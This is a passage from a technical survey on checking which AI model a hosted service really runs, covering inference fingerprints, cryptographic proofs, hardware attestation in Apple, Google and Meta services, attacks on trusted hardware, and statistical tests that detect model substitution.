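*DiFR* points out that these fingerprints don't show that the model chose the words. A supplier could write any text, run the correct model over it, and send valid fingerprints. This wouldn't save the supplier money, since it still has to run the correct model, but it matters to a customer who worries about deliberate interference. The fingerprints may also miss accidental faults. A bug at Anthropic that kept the model from choosing the most likely tokens went unnoticed for weeks, and some English questions received answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. Fingerprints of the internal values would probably have looked normal.

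All of these methods require the verifier to hold the weights and the full prompt, including any hidden instructions, and Token-DiFR also requires the seed. *FlashProve-Next* notes that a customer of a closed service never has these. The methods suit a company that pays someone else to host an open model, or an auditor who has been given access by the supplier. Anyone can already try Token-DiFR on a provider that hosts an open model by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the need for a seed.

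### Making replies exactly repeatable

A verifier who could reproduce a reply's numbers exactly would not need statistics. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that the variation that seems to rule this out, such as the 80 different replies from one unchanged model in the earlier example, comes mostly from unrecorded conditions and very little from chance.

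Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran open models on rented NVIDIA processors with two unmodified inference programs. Repeated runs were identical to the last bit as long as they used the same processor type, software versions, weight format, number of processors sharing each calculation, and batch size. Different processors of the same type gave identical results, and the contents of the other requests in a batch made no difference.

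Batch size is the only one of these that changes while a server is running, so the supplier would have to record one extra number each time the model runs. The only real randomness came from certain routines for models with integer weights, in which several parts of the processor add to the same total in no fixed order. Another routine for the same model avoided this randomness.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several types of NVIDIA processor on an ordinary CPU, so the verifier doesn't need the same hardware. Most of the tests covered single blocks of a model with 4 billion weights, and one covered a complete pass through it. The verifier still needs the weights, the input and a truthful record of the five conditions. A false record would normally cause a mismatch, so the rounding errors are also evidence of the setup the supplier used.

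A supplier can instead use software whose results don't depend on batch size. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for one such system, while the Chinese company DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for the routines it wrote for its V4 model. Getting identical results on different machines can slow the work more. *FlashProve-Next* reports that the software behind Verde, which lets several suppliers run the same job and resolves their disagreements, slows a single processor by 58–98% at 32-bit precision. A Verde customer doesn't have to repeat the whole job, but at least one of the suppliers must be honest.

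An organization that runs its own model has to keep the record itself. Fisa (2026), in *Caleta*, describes a program that checks a model's digest, starts llama.cpp, and records the digests and settings in use. The record is unsigned and written by the program it describes, so it doesn't prove to an outsider what ran. It also omits prompts and replies for privacy, so an investigator would need to get them elsewhere to recompute a disputed answer.

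### Proofs for people without the weights

A cryptographic proof of inference lets someone check a reply without holding the weights or repeating the computation. It works roughly like this:

1. The supplier publishes a commitment to the weights, which fixes them in the same way as a digest.
2. It runs the model and commits to all the intermediate numbers.
3. The proof system expresses each step as equations. For example, each output of a layer must equal a particular sum of products.
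4. The system combines these equations using random numbers that depend on the commitments, so the supplier can't know them while it chooses what to commit to. If one equation is false, the combined equation will almost certainly be false too.
5. The verifier checks the combined equations and a few of the committed values.

If the proof also reveals nothing about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof. Not all of the recent systems have this property:

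| System and model | Time to make the proof | What it covers | Weights stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, LLaMA-2-13B | 803 seconds | 2,048 tokens | Yes |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick (401 billion weights) | 223 seconds | One predicted token after each of 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | Yes |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds | A 4,096-token sequence, including every generated token | No |

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, gives all three figures. zkLLM dates from 2024, and Anthropic released FlashProve in 2026. The comparison is only rough because the systems ran on different hardware and proved different statements, and developers' own figures can be hard to reproduce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) ran the public version of zkLLM and estimated 25.5 minutes for 32 layers, about 1.9 times the published 803 seconds for a larger model. It estimates that published systems take about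 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, with slowdowns of 10 to 1,000 times where developers reported them.

Proofs can be slow on ordinary processors even for small models. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving 16 tokens took 104 seconds for the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and 526 seconds for a larger version. Storing the weights at 8 bits instead of 16 saved less than two seconds.

Sable is cheap enough for spot checks. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference it covers and costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. If 1% of requests involved a substitution, proofs for 300 random requests would have about a 95% chance of revealing it and would cost about $19. The verifier needs the commitment, the prompt, the reply and a 141-megabyte proof, which takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Solberg recommends Sable only for open models because it can leak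 information about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights.

### The price of an exact statement

These proofs require exact integer arithmetic, so Sable, FlashProve and similar systems replace the usual model with an integer version. Solberg found that the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the 16-bit model in 86.3% of positions, and that its perplexity was 8.3% higher. It scored only slightly lower on two standard tests, with 81.8% instead of 83.2% on general knowledge and 88.0% instead of 88.6% on school mathematics. FlashProve's integer model differed from the 16-bit one in 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another.

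An organization that wants such proofs should therefore test and approve the integer version, and the supplier must use that version to answer requests. A proof about an integer copy running beside the ordinary model would establish nothing about the ordinary model's replies.

What a proof states matters too. By default, a FlashProve proof shows that one token is the most likely continuation of a text. It doesn't cover random sampling or show whether the supplier cut a reply short. Sable's proofs cover sampling and the stopping rule.

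When a model's weights are secret, the customer can't tell from a commitment which weights it covers. The customer can still record the commitment during testing and later require proofs for the same commitment, which would show that the supplier hasn't changed the weights since the tests. If the commitment covers only the weights, the supplier could still change the hidden instructions. *FlashProve-Next* would also commit to those instructions, the number formats and the sampling rule.

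### Proving only a sample of the computation

Some newer systems reduce the work by proving only random parts of a computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) has the supplier commit to the numbers passing between all the blocks of a model and then prove a few blocks. *FlashProve-Next* reports that proving 5 of 163 blocks for Llama-2-70B took 1,259 seconds in a single run. The system picks only three of those five at random from the model's interior. Three checks would have about an 87% chance of detecting cheating in half of the interior blocks, but only about a 2% chance of detecting it in a single block.

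The supplier must not control which blocks are checked. If the choice depends only on the supplier's own commitments, the supplier can make small changes and retry until the checks miss the false blocks, which took just 12.5 milliseconds in this system. An outside source of random numbers prevents this. The system doesn't hide the weights.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports committing to a run of Llama-2-7B in 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. The verifier receives about 3.4 megabytes, containing the values and weights along a path through the network, and checks them in 12 milliseconds. This reveals some of the weights, and because a path covers only part of the computation, the guarantee against small changes is much weaker than a full proof's.

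*FlashProve-Next* is the most ambitious attempt to serve customers of secret models. It leaves the supplier's ordinary floating-point software in place and checks that each sampled step stays within the rounding error an honest processor could produce. To check a reply, a customer needs only the published commitment, the request, the visible reply and the proof. In tests on five models, the error limits rejected none of about 3.8 million honest steps.

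Proving a reply is still slow. For Qwen3-0.6B, a model with only 0.6 billion weights, a proof with 153 samples took 450 seconds of GPU computation, and the whole process took about 103 times as long as producing the reply. The design therefore relies for now on proving about 1% of replies, chosen after the supplier has committed to all of them. The mathematical argument that the fastest version hides the weights is also incomplete.

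Under the default settings, a supplier could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply and still pass. Switching a whole request to a cheaper model would exceed this limit, but changing a few important words would not. When the supplier can generate the random choices itself, the default is 315 samples, which allows for a supplier making up to 2⁶⁴ attempts to find a set that misses its changes. Lowering the tolerance from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples to 2,073, and the proof then takes about 6.6 times as much computation.

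## Hardware attestation of a running model

Hardware attestation takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof because the customer relies on the processor's maker instead of a proof of the computation. The maker vouches for the key that signs the report on the machine's software. The customer doesn't need the weights or a second machine to repeat the work.

### From stored files to a running machine

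On AMD's server processors, a small separate security processor takes the first measurement, called the launch digest. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes the chain of checks for one AI service. The launch digest covers the firmware, the operating system's kernel and its options, and a small set of startup files. Those files contain the digest of the main file system, and a program in the file system checks the applications. Altering the kernel changes the launch digest, and altering the file system makes the next check fail.

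Measured boot records which software started, but an administrator could still change that software in memory afterwards. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is meant to prevent this by using hardware to isolate part of the computer, so that no other software, including the host's operating system, can read or alter what is inside. Early TEEs protected a single program, in what Intel calls an enclave. Newer ones, such as AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others), known as a confidential VM.

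The hardware must sign the attestation report with a key that the operator doesn't control. Each AMD server processor derives its signing key from a secret unique to that chip and the version numbers of its firmware, and AMD's certificates verify that the key belongs to an AMD chip. A valid signature therefore shows that the chip is genuine and which firmware it has, because a chip with older firmware signs with a different key.

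An operator could save a good report in January and present it again in June. To prevent this, the verifier sends a random number with each request and rejects any report that doesn't include it.

### One request through a CPU and a GPU

Meta's service summarizes WhatsApp messages and suggests replies, using AMD processors and NVIDIA's H100 GPUs. Slightly simplified, a request goes like this:

1. A server starts a confidential VM, and the security processor measures its software.
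2. If the VM will run a model, it asks the GPU for a signed report of its own. It compares the report with the values that NVIDIA publishes for the firmware and drivers, and shuts down if they differ.
3. The VM loads the service's programs, weights and prompts, and checks each digest against a signed entry in a public log.
4. The user's phone sends a random number.
5. The VM creates a new pair of keys. It bundles the random number with its certificates and log entries, and passes the digests of the public key and the bundle to the security processor.
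6. The security processor signs a report that contains these two digests, the launch digest and the firmware versions.
7. The phone checks the signature, the random number, the measurements and the log entries. If everything matches, it sends the messages in a form that only this VM can decrypt.
8. The VM passes the request to another confidential VM that runs the model, after checking that one in the same way. The second VM sends the data to its GPU over an encrypted connection, and the reply returns by the same route.

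The public key in step 5 connects the report to the conversation. Without it, an attacker could forward a genuine report from a protected machine while reading the user's messages on an unprotected one.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with Intel's TDX and a newer generation of GPU. The GPU releases the session keys only after the chain of reports is verified. The newer GPUs also encrypt the links between them, while H100-generation GPUs encrypt neither these links nor their own memory. To protect the unencrypted links, Meta relies partly on their speed and on the lack of commercial equipment for tapping them. The lack of link encryption matters most for large models, which have to run on several GPUs.

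The GPU's report can't make up for bad software in the VM. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) points out that the VM holds the sensitive data before the GPU receives it and has full power to configure the GPU. An intruder inside the VM would therefore not need to attack the GPU.

### Getting the weights into the report

An attestation report that covers only the software does not identify the model. Weights can take up hundreds of gigabytes, so a server usually reads them from disk after startup, when the launch digest is already fixed. Two servers running the same software but different models would therefore have the same launch digest.

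The simplest remedy is to write the weights' digest into the software image, along with code that loads only weights matching that digest. Changing the permitted weights then changes the launch digest, but every new model needs a new image.

Alternatively, the software can compute the digest of whatever weights it loads and put the result in the report. Both AMD and Intel leave a field in the report for software to fill in. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, use this field on Intel's processors. It combines four things:

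field = operation ‖ random number ‖ digests of inputs ‖ digests of outputs

The symbol ‖ means concatenation. For a single question, the inputs are the question, the weights and the tokenizer, and the output is the reply. The signed report therefore ties one reply to one set of weights, and it also includes the GPU's report.

The processor signs the field containing the digest of the model's weights without checking whether the digest is correct. An operator could therefore run software that loads a cheaper model and reports the digest of the approved one. To rule this out, the verifier has to check the launch digest first, which confirms that the code that filled in the field measures the weights correctly.

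Weights are only one part of an approved configuration. Chantasantitam and colleagues' format for a single reply has no separate place for the system prompt or the temperature, so a customer would need to set these in the measured software or include them in the recorded question. Meta's bundle can cover more, because Meta also registers the digests of its system prompts and the thresholds for its safety checks.

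### What Apple, Google and Meta let outsiders check

The best-known services that use hardware attestation show what is practical at scale, but their designers mainly wanted to keep users' data private, not to verify that the running model is the approved one.

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* rules out any special access that would let staff bypass the privacy protections, even during a serious outage. A device encrypts its request only for servers whose measurements match a release in a public append-only log. Willison (2024), in *11th June 2024*, quotes Apple's promise to publish the software images of every production build. The promise does not mention model weights.

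In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centers, where it runs on Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, devices will still trust only software that Apple has approved. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service for Gemini models. The user's device checks a front-end server, which runs in an AMD confidential VM. The models run on servers with Google's TPU chips. Google's systems check those servers against internal reference values and give them credentials only if they pass, so the device trusts them indirectly.

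| Service | What an outsider can check | What an outsider has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, on its own chips | Download each release, check the log's consistency, and boot the software on a Mac | The chips and their attestation keys, both Apple's |
| Apple, on Google's machines | The same binaries, and live servers in a research mode, once Apple provides them | Apple's record of which machines belong to the service |
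| Google | Digests of the server programs in a public ledger, and a summary of an outside audit | Google's checks on the servers that run the models |
| Meta | The attestation reports for one's own requests, the log entries, and (for eligible researchers) the programs | The contents of the weights and system prompts |

Apple gives researchers the most resources. Its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists tools for modifying the software and running it with demonstration models. Researchers can use these tools to look for flaws in the software, but not to test the model that answers users. The security company Trail of Bits praised parts of the design in its assessment, *PCC* (2024), but warned that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys.

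Google gave outsiders the least to check at its launch in November 2025. It published digests of its programs before running the programs, but outsiders could not yet inspect the attestation evidence. Google said it planned to allow this in later releases. Its paper does not mention publishing digests of the weights.

Meta's design comes closest to what an organization would need to track a model. Meta records digests of the weights and prompts in the log but keeps the files private. Outsiders can therefore see that Meta has registered a new model, but they can't find out what changed or test the weights. WhatsApp users can export a report covering every protected machine that handled their data.

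The log is weaker than the ledgers described earlier. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs it and signs a numbered, timestamped entry for each digest. Meta notes that it is a simple log and not a Merkle tree, so outsiders must trust Cloudflare more not to rewrite or hide entries.

Meta also guards reasonably well against outdated releases. Entries for the base software expire after weeks, and entries for models expire after months. Meta publishes a new list of withdrawn artifacts every three hours, and each list's signature is valid for 24 hours. A host that withheld the latest list could therefore hide a withdrawal for about a day at most.

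None of this requires the customer's approval. A phone accepts any model that Meta has registered, unless Meta has withdrawn it or let it expire, and an Apple device accepts whatever software Apple approves. A hospital that wanted to stay on release 14 would need a verifier that accepts only the digests in the hospital's own ledger.

### Binding a test result to a model

If a laboratory runs a test inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), the same hardware can sign a statement that specific test code, applied to a specific model and test data, produced the reported score. Readers of the test report then don't have to rely on the laboratory's word alone.

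*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) is an early hardware attestation system for models, built with Intel enclaves. A small measuring program computes the digests of the model and the test data, runs the test and puts the result in a signed report. The verifier has a list of which properties each measuring program is allowed to attest, so it rejects a claim about the training data from an enclave that measures accuracy.

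The models were tiny, with about 12,000 to 14.7 million weights. Measuring and signing added at most 0.35% to the running time of accuracy tests. Producing similar reports on training data and training runs added at most about 2%.

Reports on single replies added proportionally much more time, between 39% and 3,955%. The overhead was highest for the smallest model, which answered in less than a millisecond, while the hardware took about 29 milliseconds to sign. Duddu and colleagues suggest having the hardware attest a new signing key once, which the enclave then uses to sign each reply in software. Their table lists the resulting overhead as 0.17% to 1.17%, but the times in the same table work out to 17% to 117%, which is still a large improvement.

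*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a language model. A supplier doesn't want to hand over its weights, and an auditor doesn't want to reveal the test questions, because the supplier could train the model on them. In this design, both parties check the enclave's attestation and then send the enclave their encrypted files. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score in a log with the digests of the model, the test code and the questions. When the supplier later serves the model from another enclave, that enclave compares the weights with the published digest and stops if they differ. Users then receive a signed statement that links their prompt and reply to the model and its score.

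The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. These enclaves had no GPU and little memory, so the researchers stored the weights at 4 bits each. They sent the model 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarizing and toxic replies.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens | Score on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
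| Enclave, 4-bit model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary CPU, 4-bit model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary CPU, which cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU. By the paper's table, the enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, and it would take nearly three minutes to generate a 300-token reply. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with a confidential mode could reduce the overhead to about 5 times.

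They also let a supplier test a quantized copy and serve the full model, with a signed statement that the copy was made from the full model. They consider the copy's results a valid approximation of the full model's. This seems too generous, since the two scored 51.4% and 58.9% in their own tests, although other differences between the setups may explain part of the gap. The score should apply only to the version tested.

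Chantasantitam and colleagues, who include several of the *Laminator* researchers, brought the method to current hardware. They used an Intel confidential VM with an H100 GPU, and models with 3.8 to 8 billion weights. In a session of 50 questions, attestation made the work take 4–13% longer. For a single question it took between 1.8 and 3 times as long. (The paper gives lower percentages, about 4–11% and 46–66%, because it divides the extra time by the new total instead of the original time.)

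Nearly all the extra time went into computing digests of the model. For the 8-billion-weight model, which takes up 15 gigabytes, this took about 27 seconds whether the user asked one question or 50. A server that loads the weights once and keeps them in protected memory could spread this time over weeks of requests. Computing the digests on the GPU, as Sentry does, could also reduce the time.

Test data needs more care if it stays on an ordinary disk, because the host could replace a question after the software has measured the file. Chantasantitam and colleagues measure each record as the program reads it. A normal digest would depend on the reading order, which is often random during training, so they turn each record *d* and its position *i* into a number and multiply the numbers together:

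*H* = *h*(*d*₁, 1) × *h*(*d*₂, 2) × … × *h*(*dₙ*, *n*)

The calculation uses remainders after division by a very large prime, so the result has a fixed size. The records can be read in any order without changing *H*, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, but replacing a record or moving it to another position changes *H*. On the general knowledge test, this made the run 8–13% longer, compared with 1–3% when the questions fitted in protected memory.

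The same system can attest quantization by signing a statement that a particular 4-bit copy came from a particular original. Quantizing with attestation took about 5% longer than quantizing alone. A customer could then accept the quantized copy without recomputing it, and the publisher would not need to disclose its build environment, but the customer would have to trust Intel and NVIDIA.

### Attacks on the hardware

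Two practical attacks published in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, weakened trust in the protected environments in current processors. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), both exposed secrets that the hardware was supposed to protect, but they required someone to install a device inside the machine. Machines in well-guarded data centers are therefore harder to attack this way.

The most serious consequence for attestation is the possible theft of signing keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that TEE.fail could recover a key that supports attestation on Intel's TDX. Someone with such a key could sign a report for an unprotected machine, and the report would pass every signature check. If the verifier accepts any genuine chip, the stolen key could come from a machine outside the supplier's data center.

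AMD's security guarantees exclude physical attacks. In response to an earlier attack, the company added a memory check at startup, and the attestation report shows whether the check ran. AMD also publishes advisories on newer attacks. However, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a later physical attack that bypassed this kind of check, and *TEE Anchor* concludes that fixing the underlying weakness requires a hardware change. Existing processors will therefore remain exposed to anyone with the right access.

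*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, argues that the new attacks confirm that AMD was right to exclude physical access from its threat model. This describes the product fairly but is uncomfortable for customers because, as the introduction acknowledges, in most clouds one company both owns the hardware and runs the software that attestation is supposed to guard against. Customers have to trust that company not to open its own machines, while distrusting it in every other respect. A supplier suspected of secretly swapping the model may have both the motive and the physical access to do so.

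Guarding the building also does not stop attacks that need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reports a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind the attestation keys on AMD's Milan generation of server processors. The signing key is derived from this secret and the firmware version, so an attacker with the secret could presumably produce the key for the newest firmware. An attestation report would then be weak evidence that such a machine is fully updated.

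Operators can limit the damage by accepting only machines they know. Meta registers the identities of its authorized machines in the log, which should stop someone from using a key stolen from a chip elsewhere. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware in its service. For components that could leak users' data, Apple also requires evidence from at least two independent makers, so one stolen key shouldn't be enough. Another advantage of Apple's arrangement is that the company keeping the list doesn't own the machines.

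### What the customer still has to trust

Every report depends on the chip maker, which issues the certificates and designs the hardware that does the measuring. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several makers, so that each reader can rely on whichever maker they trust. This would make the model and the test questions harder to keep secret, because both would be in several protected environments, and a break in any one of them would reveal both.

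It is easy to overlook who controls the **verifier**. The WhatsApp app, which Meta writes, performs the checks for Meta's service. In Chantasantitam and colleagues' prototype, an online service run by NVIDIA checks the GPU's report. An organization that wants independent evidence should run its own verifier and decide which firmware versions and machines to accept. A site without an outside connection would need another way to obtain current certificates.

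The verifier also needs correct **reference values**. If the supplier provides the expected launch digest without the software behind it, a match shows only that the server is running what the supplier intended. To learn more, the customer has to inspect the software, and ideally rebuild it from source and get the same digest. The values also change often. Meta releases a new base image every week to include security fixes, so a customer who insisted on approving each one would have to approve 52 a year, even if the model never changed.

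Finally, the **code that loads the weights** may be flawed. *AMD SEV-SNP* says attestation proves "what code was loaded, not that the code is correct." The host supplies the files, and Meta lists among its threats a host that alters a file while the VM is loading it. If the code reads the file once to measure it and again to load it, the host could alter the file between the two reads, and the hardware would sign a report that doesn't show the change.

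Only people who read the code can find such a mistake. NCC Group (2025), a security company, reviewed Meta's service, including its attestation, its log proofs, and its choice of models and prompts. A review like this is good evidence about the version examined, but the customer needs some assurance that later versions have not introduced a flaw in the loading code.

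## Tests from outside and incidents in deployed services

Most hosted services give customers no attestation report, so anyone checking the model has only its replies. Statistical tests can compare these replies with a reference, and running the cheapest one every hour costs about 14 cents a year. These tests can detect that a service has changed, or that its model differs from the one advertised, but they can't show why. The best evidence about causes comes from what companies have published after incidents.

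### Comparing two sets of replies

Because an unchanged model's replies vary, two different replies to one prompt don't prove that anything has changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compared many replies at once. The auditor sends the same prompts to a service and to a reference copy of the model, then takes pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions where their tokens match. In simplified form, the distance between the two sets is:

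distance = *a* + *b* − 2*c*

Here *a* is the average number of matches between two reference replies, *b* is the average between two replies from the service, and *c* is the average between a reference reply and a service reply. If the service runs the reference model, all three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. If *a* and *b* are both 12 and *c* is 9, the distance is 6.

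To find out whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the replies between the two sets and recalculate the distance, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the auditor concludes that the models differ. With this threshold, an honest service has about a 5% chance of failing the test.

Gao and colleagues tried the method on altered copies of five open models, using 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each. In the median case, it detected a quantized or watermarked copy 77.4% of the time. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a company recognize its own text. The method also detected every swap between two different models, except within Meta's Llama family, where the rate fell to about 75% for some pairs.

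Audits in the summer of 2024 covered 31 endpoints, each serving one of four Llama models from one of nine companies. Each audit cost at most a dollar. An endpoint passed if its replies matched those from Meta's published weights at 32-bit or 16-bit precision. Eleven failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Some of the differences were large. Replies from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as replies from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

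A pass is harder to interpret. Together, another of the nine companies, had disclosed that it used quantization, yet all its endpoints passed. Either the endpoints in the audit were not quantized or the test missed the quantization. (Liang co-founded Together, as the paper discloses.) *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test on three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. At one of them, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official versions on mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, a pass does not certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the samples the auditor collected.

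### How a supplier could evade the tests

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how well such methods work when a supplier tries to cheat. Their controlled experiments don't show how often real suppliers cheat.

The easiest substitution for a provider is to serve an 8-bit copy of the advertised model. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers on 10,000 outputs from each version to tell the copies from the originals, and their accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance. Benchmarks did little better. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. Asking the model what it is doesn't work either, since models can rarely report their own precision correctly and the system prompt can instruct them to give another name.

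Gao's test also performed worse in these experiments than in the original paper. With the smaller models, it detected an 8-bit copy less than 20% of the time, even when every reply came from the copy. It worked better on larger models, but when the supplier mixed replies so that only 20% came from the copy, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false alarm rate. The gap between the two papers is hard to explain fully because they used similar prompts and reply lengths. It may be partly because Gao's median also covers watermarks and 4-bit copies, which probably alter the text more than 8-bit rounding does.

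Besides mixing replies, a supplier could recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. It could also keep its temperature setting secret, so that a low score might be due to the setting rather than a substituted model, or stop returning the token probabilities that more sensitive tests need. In March 2025, four of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues compared, including Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock, returned no token probabilities.

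As with random spot checks, more queries can overcome mixing, but only if the substitute's replies stand out. If the supplier uses the substitute for a share *ε* of requests, and a fraction *q* of the substitute's replies look wrong, a 95% chance of seeing at least one suspicious reply requires about *m* queries:

*m* = ln(20) ÷ (*ε* × *q*)

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured *q* for a 4-bit copy of a very small Qwen model. With a prompt that allowed many different answers, *q* was 0.42, so an auditor would need about 72 queries if the supplier used the copy for a tenth of its requests, and over 700 if it used the copy for one request in a hundred. With a more predictable prompt, *q* was 0.06, barely above the 5% false-alarm level, so that prompt is nearly useless. The paper found that the result also depends on the model.

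The same audit is designed not to flag small changes in temperature, because it tests only whether the base model is the right one. This suits a customer who suspects a reseller of fraud, but a hospital that approved a particular temperature would want those changes flagged.

Closed models are harder to test because outsiders have no weights to use as a reference. For each model it tests, *KBF* (2026) records a reference fingerprint from a live service, reached through the gateway OpenRouter with the provider fixed and automatic rerouting turned off. A later match shows that the service still behaves as it did on the day of the recording. If the supplier had replaced the approved model before the fingerprint was recorded, the replacement would pass. Customers can avoid this by recording the fingerprint while they run their approval tests.

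### Tracking token probabilities

Some services return log probabilities with each reply. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely tokens, and they contain much more information than the chosen token alone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses them in a simple test in which the auditor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and repeats this several times.

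Rounding makes the log probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the auditor averages them for each candidate token. Suppose one token's average moves from −1.20 to −1.26 and another's from −2.10 to −2.02. The absolute changes are 0.06 and 0.08, and their mean, 0.07, is the test statistic. To see whether 0.07 is unusual, the auditor shuffles the replies between the earlier and later groups and recomputes the statistic.

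Chauvin and Le Merrer's team tested the log-probability method on 290 altered versions of five open models with up to 8 billion weights. It scored an AUC of 0.915 out of 1 and could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Gao's test scored 0.670, and a set of 100 algebra questions scored 0.878. The margins of error for the algebra questions and the log-probability method overlap, so the method's clearest advantage over the questions is price. At GPT-4.1's rates, hourly checks for a year would cost $332 with the questions, $146 with Gao's test and $0.14 with log probabilities.

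Every method had more trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a common way of training adapters. In one Qwen model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning. The method might still detect changes that ordinary tests miss. Su and colleagues' hidden instruction, for example, lengthened the system prompt, which probably shifted the probabilities of the first token.

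The team also checked 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or roughly one change per endpoint every 14 months. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models and none were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The test flagged a change only when its statistic exceeded the recent average by at least 12 standard deviations, so it may have missed smaller changes. Without the providers' records, nobody can calculate the true detection rate or the number of false alarms.

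A supplier can defeat the method by not returning log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned them. A supplier could also recognize the test prompt, the letter "x", and return stored log probabilities, although varying the prompts would make this harder. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, but not through its own interface, which makes one-token checks through OpenRouter more expensive. The method would also miss changes that don't affect the first token, such as a setting that shortens answers at busy times.

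### Tests that need only the tokens

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to do without log probabilities. They look for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the first token of the reply. A model divides its scores by the temperature *T* before turning them into probabilities, so if one token leads the other by *d*, the chance of choosing it is:

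1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*))

With an exact tie, *d* is 0 and the chance is 50% at any temperature. If an update moves *d* to 0.02, the chance at a temperature of 1 rises to 50.5%, a change that would take thousands of requests to detect. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 88%. A prompt with one clearly most likely token won't reveal the update at such a low temperature, because the model gives the same token before and after it.

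Limited numerical precision makes exact ties common enough to find, even though they should be rare. The researchers sent random short prompts three times each at temperature zero and kept those that produced more than one answer. They found at least one such prompt for 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints, depending on how extensively they searched.

A check then sends five of these prompts three times each. If a tie has broken, the three answers will usually agree. Three answers to an exactly tied prompt also agree by chance a quarter of the time, but this happens for all five prompts only about once in a thousand checks. On a benchmark of altered models, hourly checks reached an AUC of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year, while the best text-only alternative, a version of Gao's test, reached 0.88 for $67 a year.

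The team monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together's public changelog confirmed one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Customers who read the changelog would have known, but software that used the old name began receiving the other model's answers.

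| Test | Replies for one check | Live endpoints covered | Detection in controlled trials | How a supplier could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's comparison of replies | About 250 | 31 | 77.4% in the median case | Use the substitute for only some requests |
| Text classifier | Not fixed; training took 10,000 per version | None | About 50% for 8-bit copies, the same as chance | Serve an 8-bit copy |
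| Log probability tracking | 10, of one token each | 189 | AUC of 0.915 | Withhold the probabilities, or store answers to known prompts |
| Border inputs | 15, of one token each | 53 | AUC of 0.9 | Send repeated short prompts to the original model |

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) goes further and tries to estimate the share of requests that another model answered. A reliable estimate would help a customer demand a refund, but it wouldn't show why the supplier used another model.

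### Why a difference does not reveal its cause

New weights, quantization, an edited prompt or a different processor can each shift a model's output probabilities. A test that compares outputs can measure the size of the shift, but many different changes could produce a shift of the same size. In Gao's audit, for instance, Perplexity's replies varied less than those of the original model. Either a lower temperature or an altered model could have caused this.

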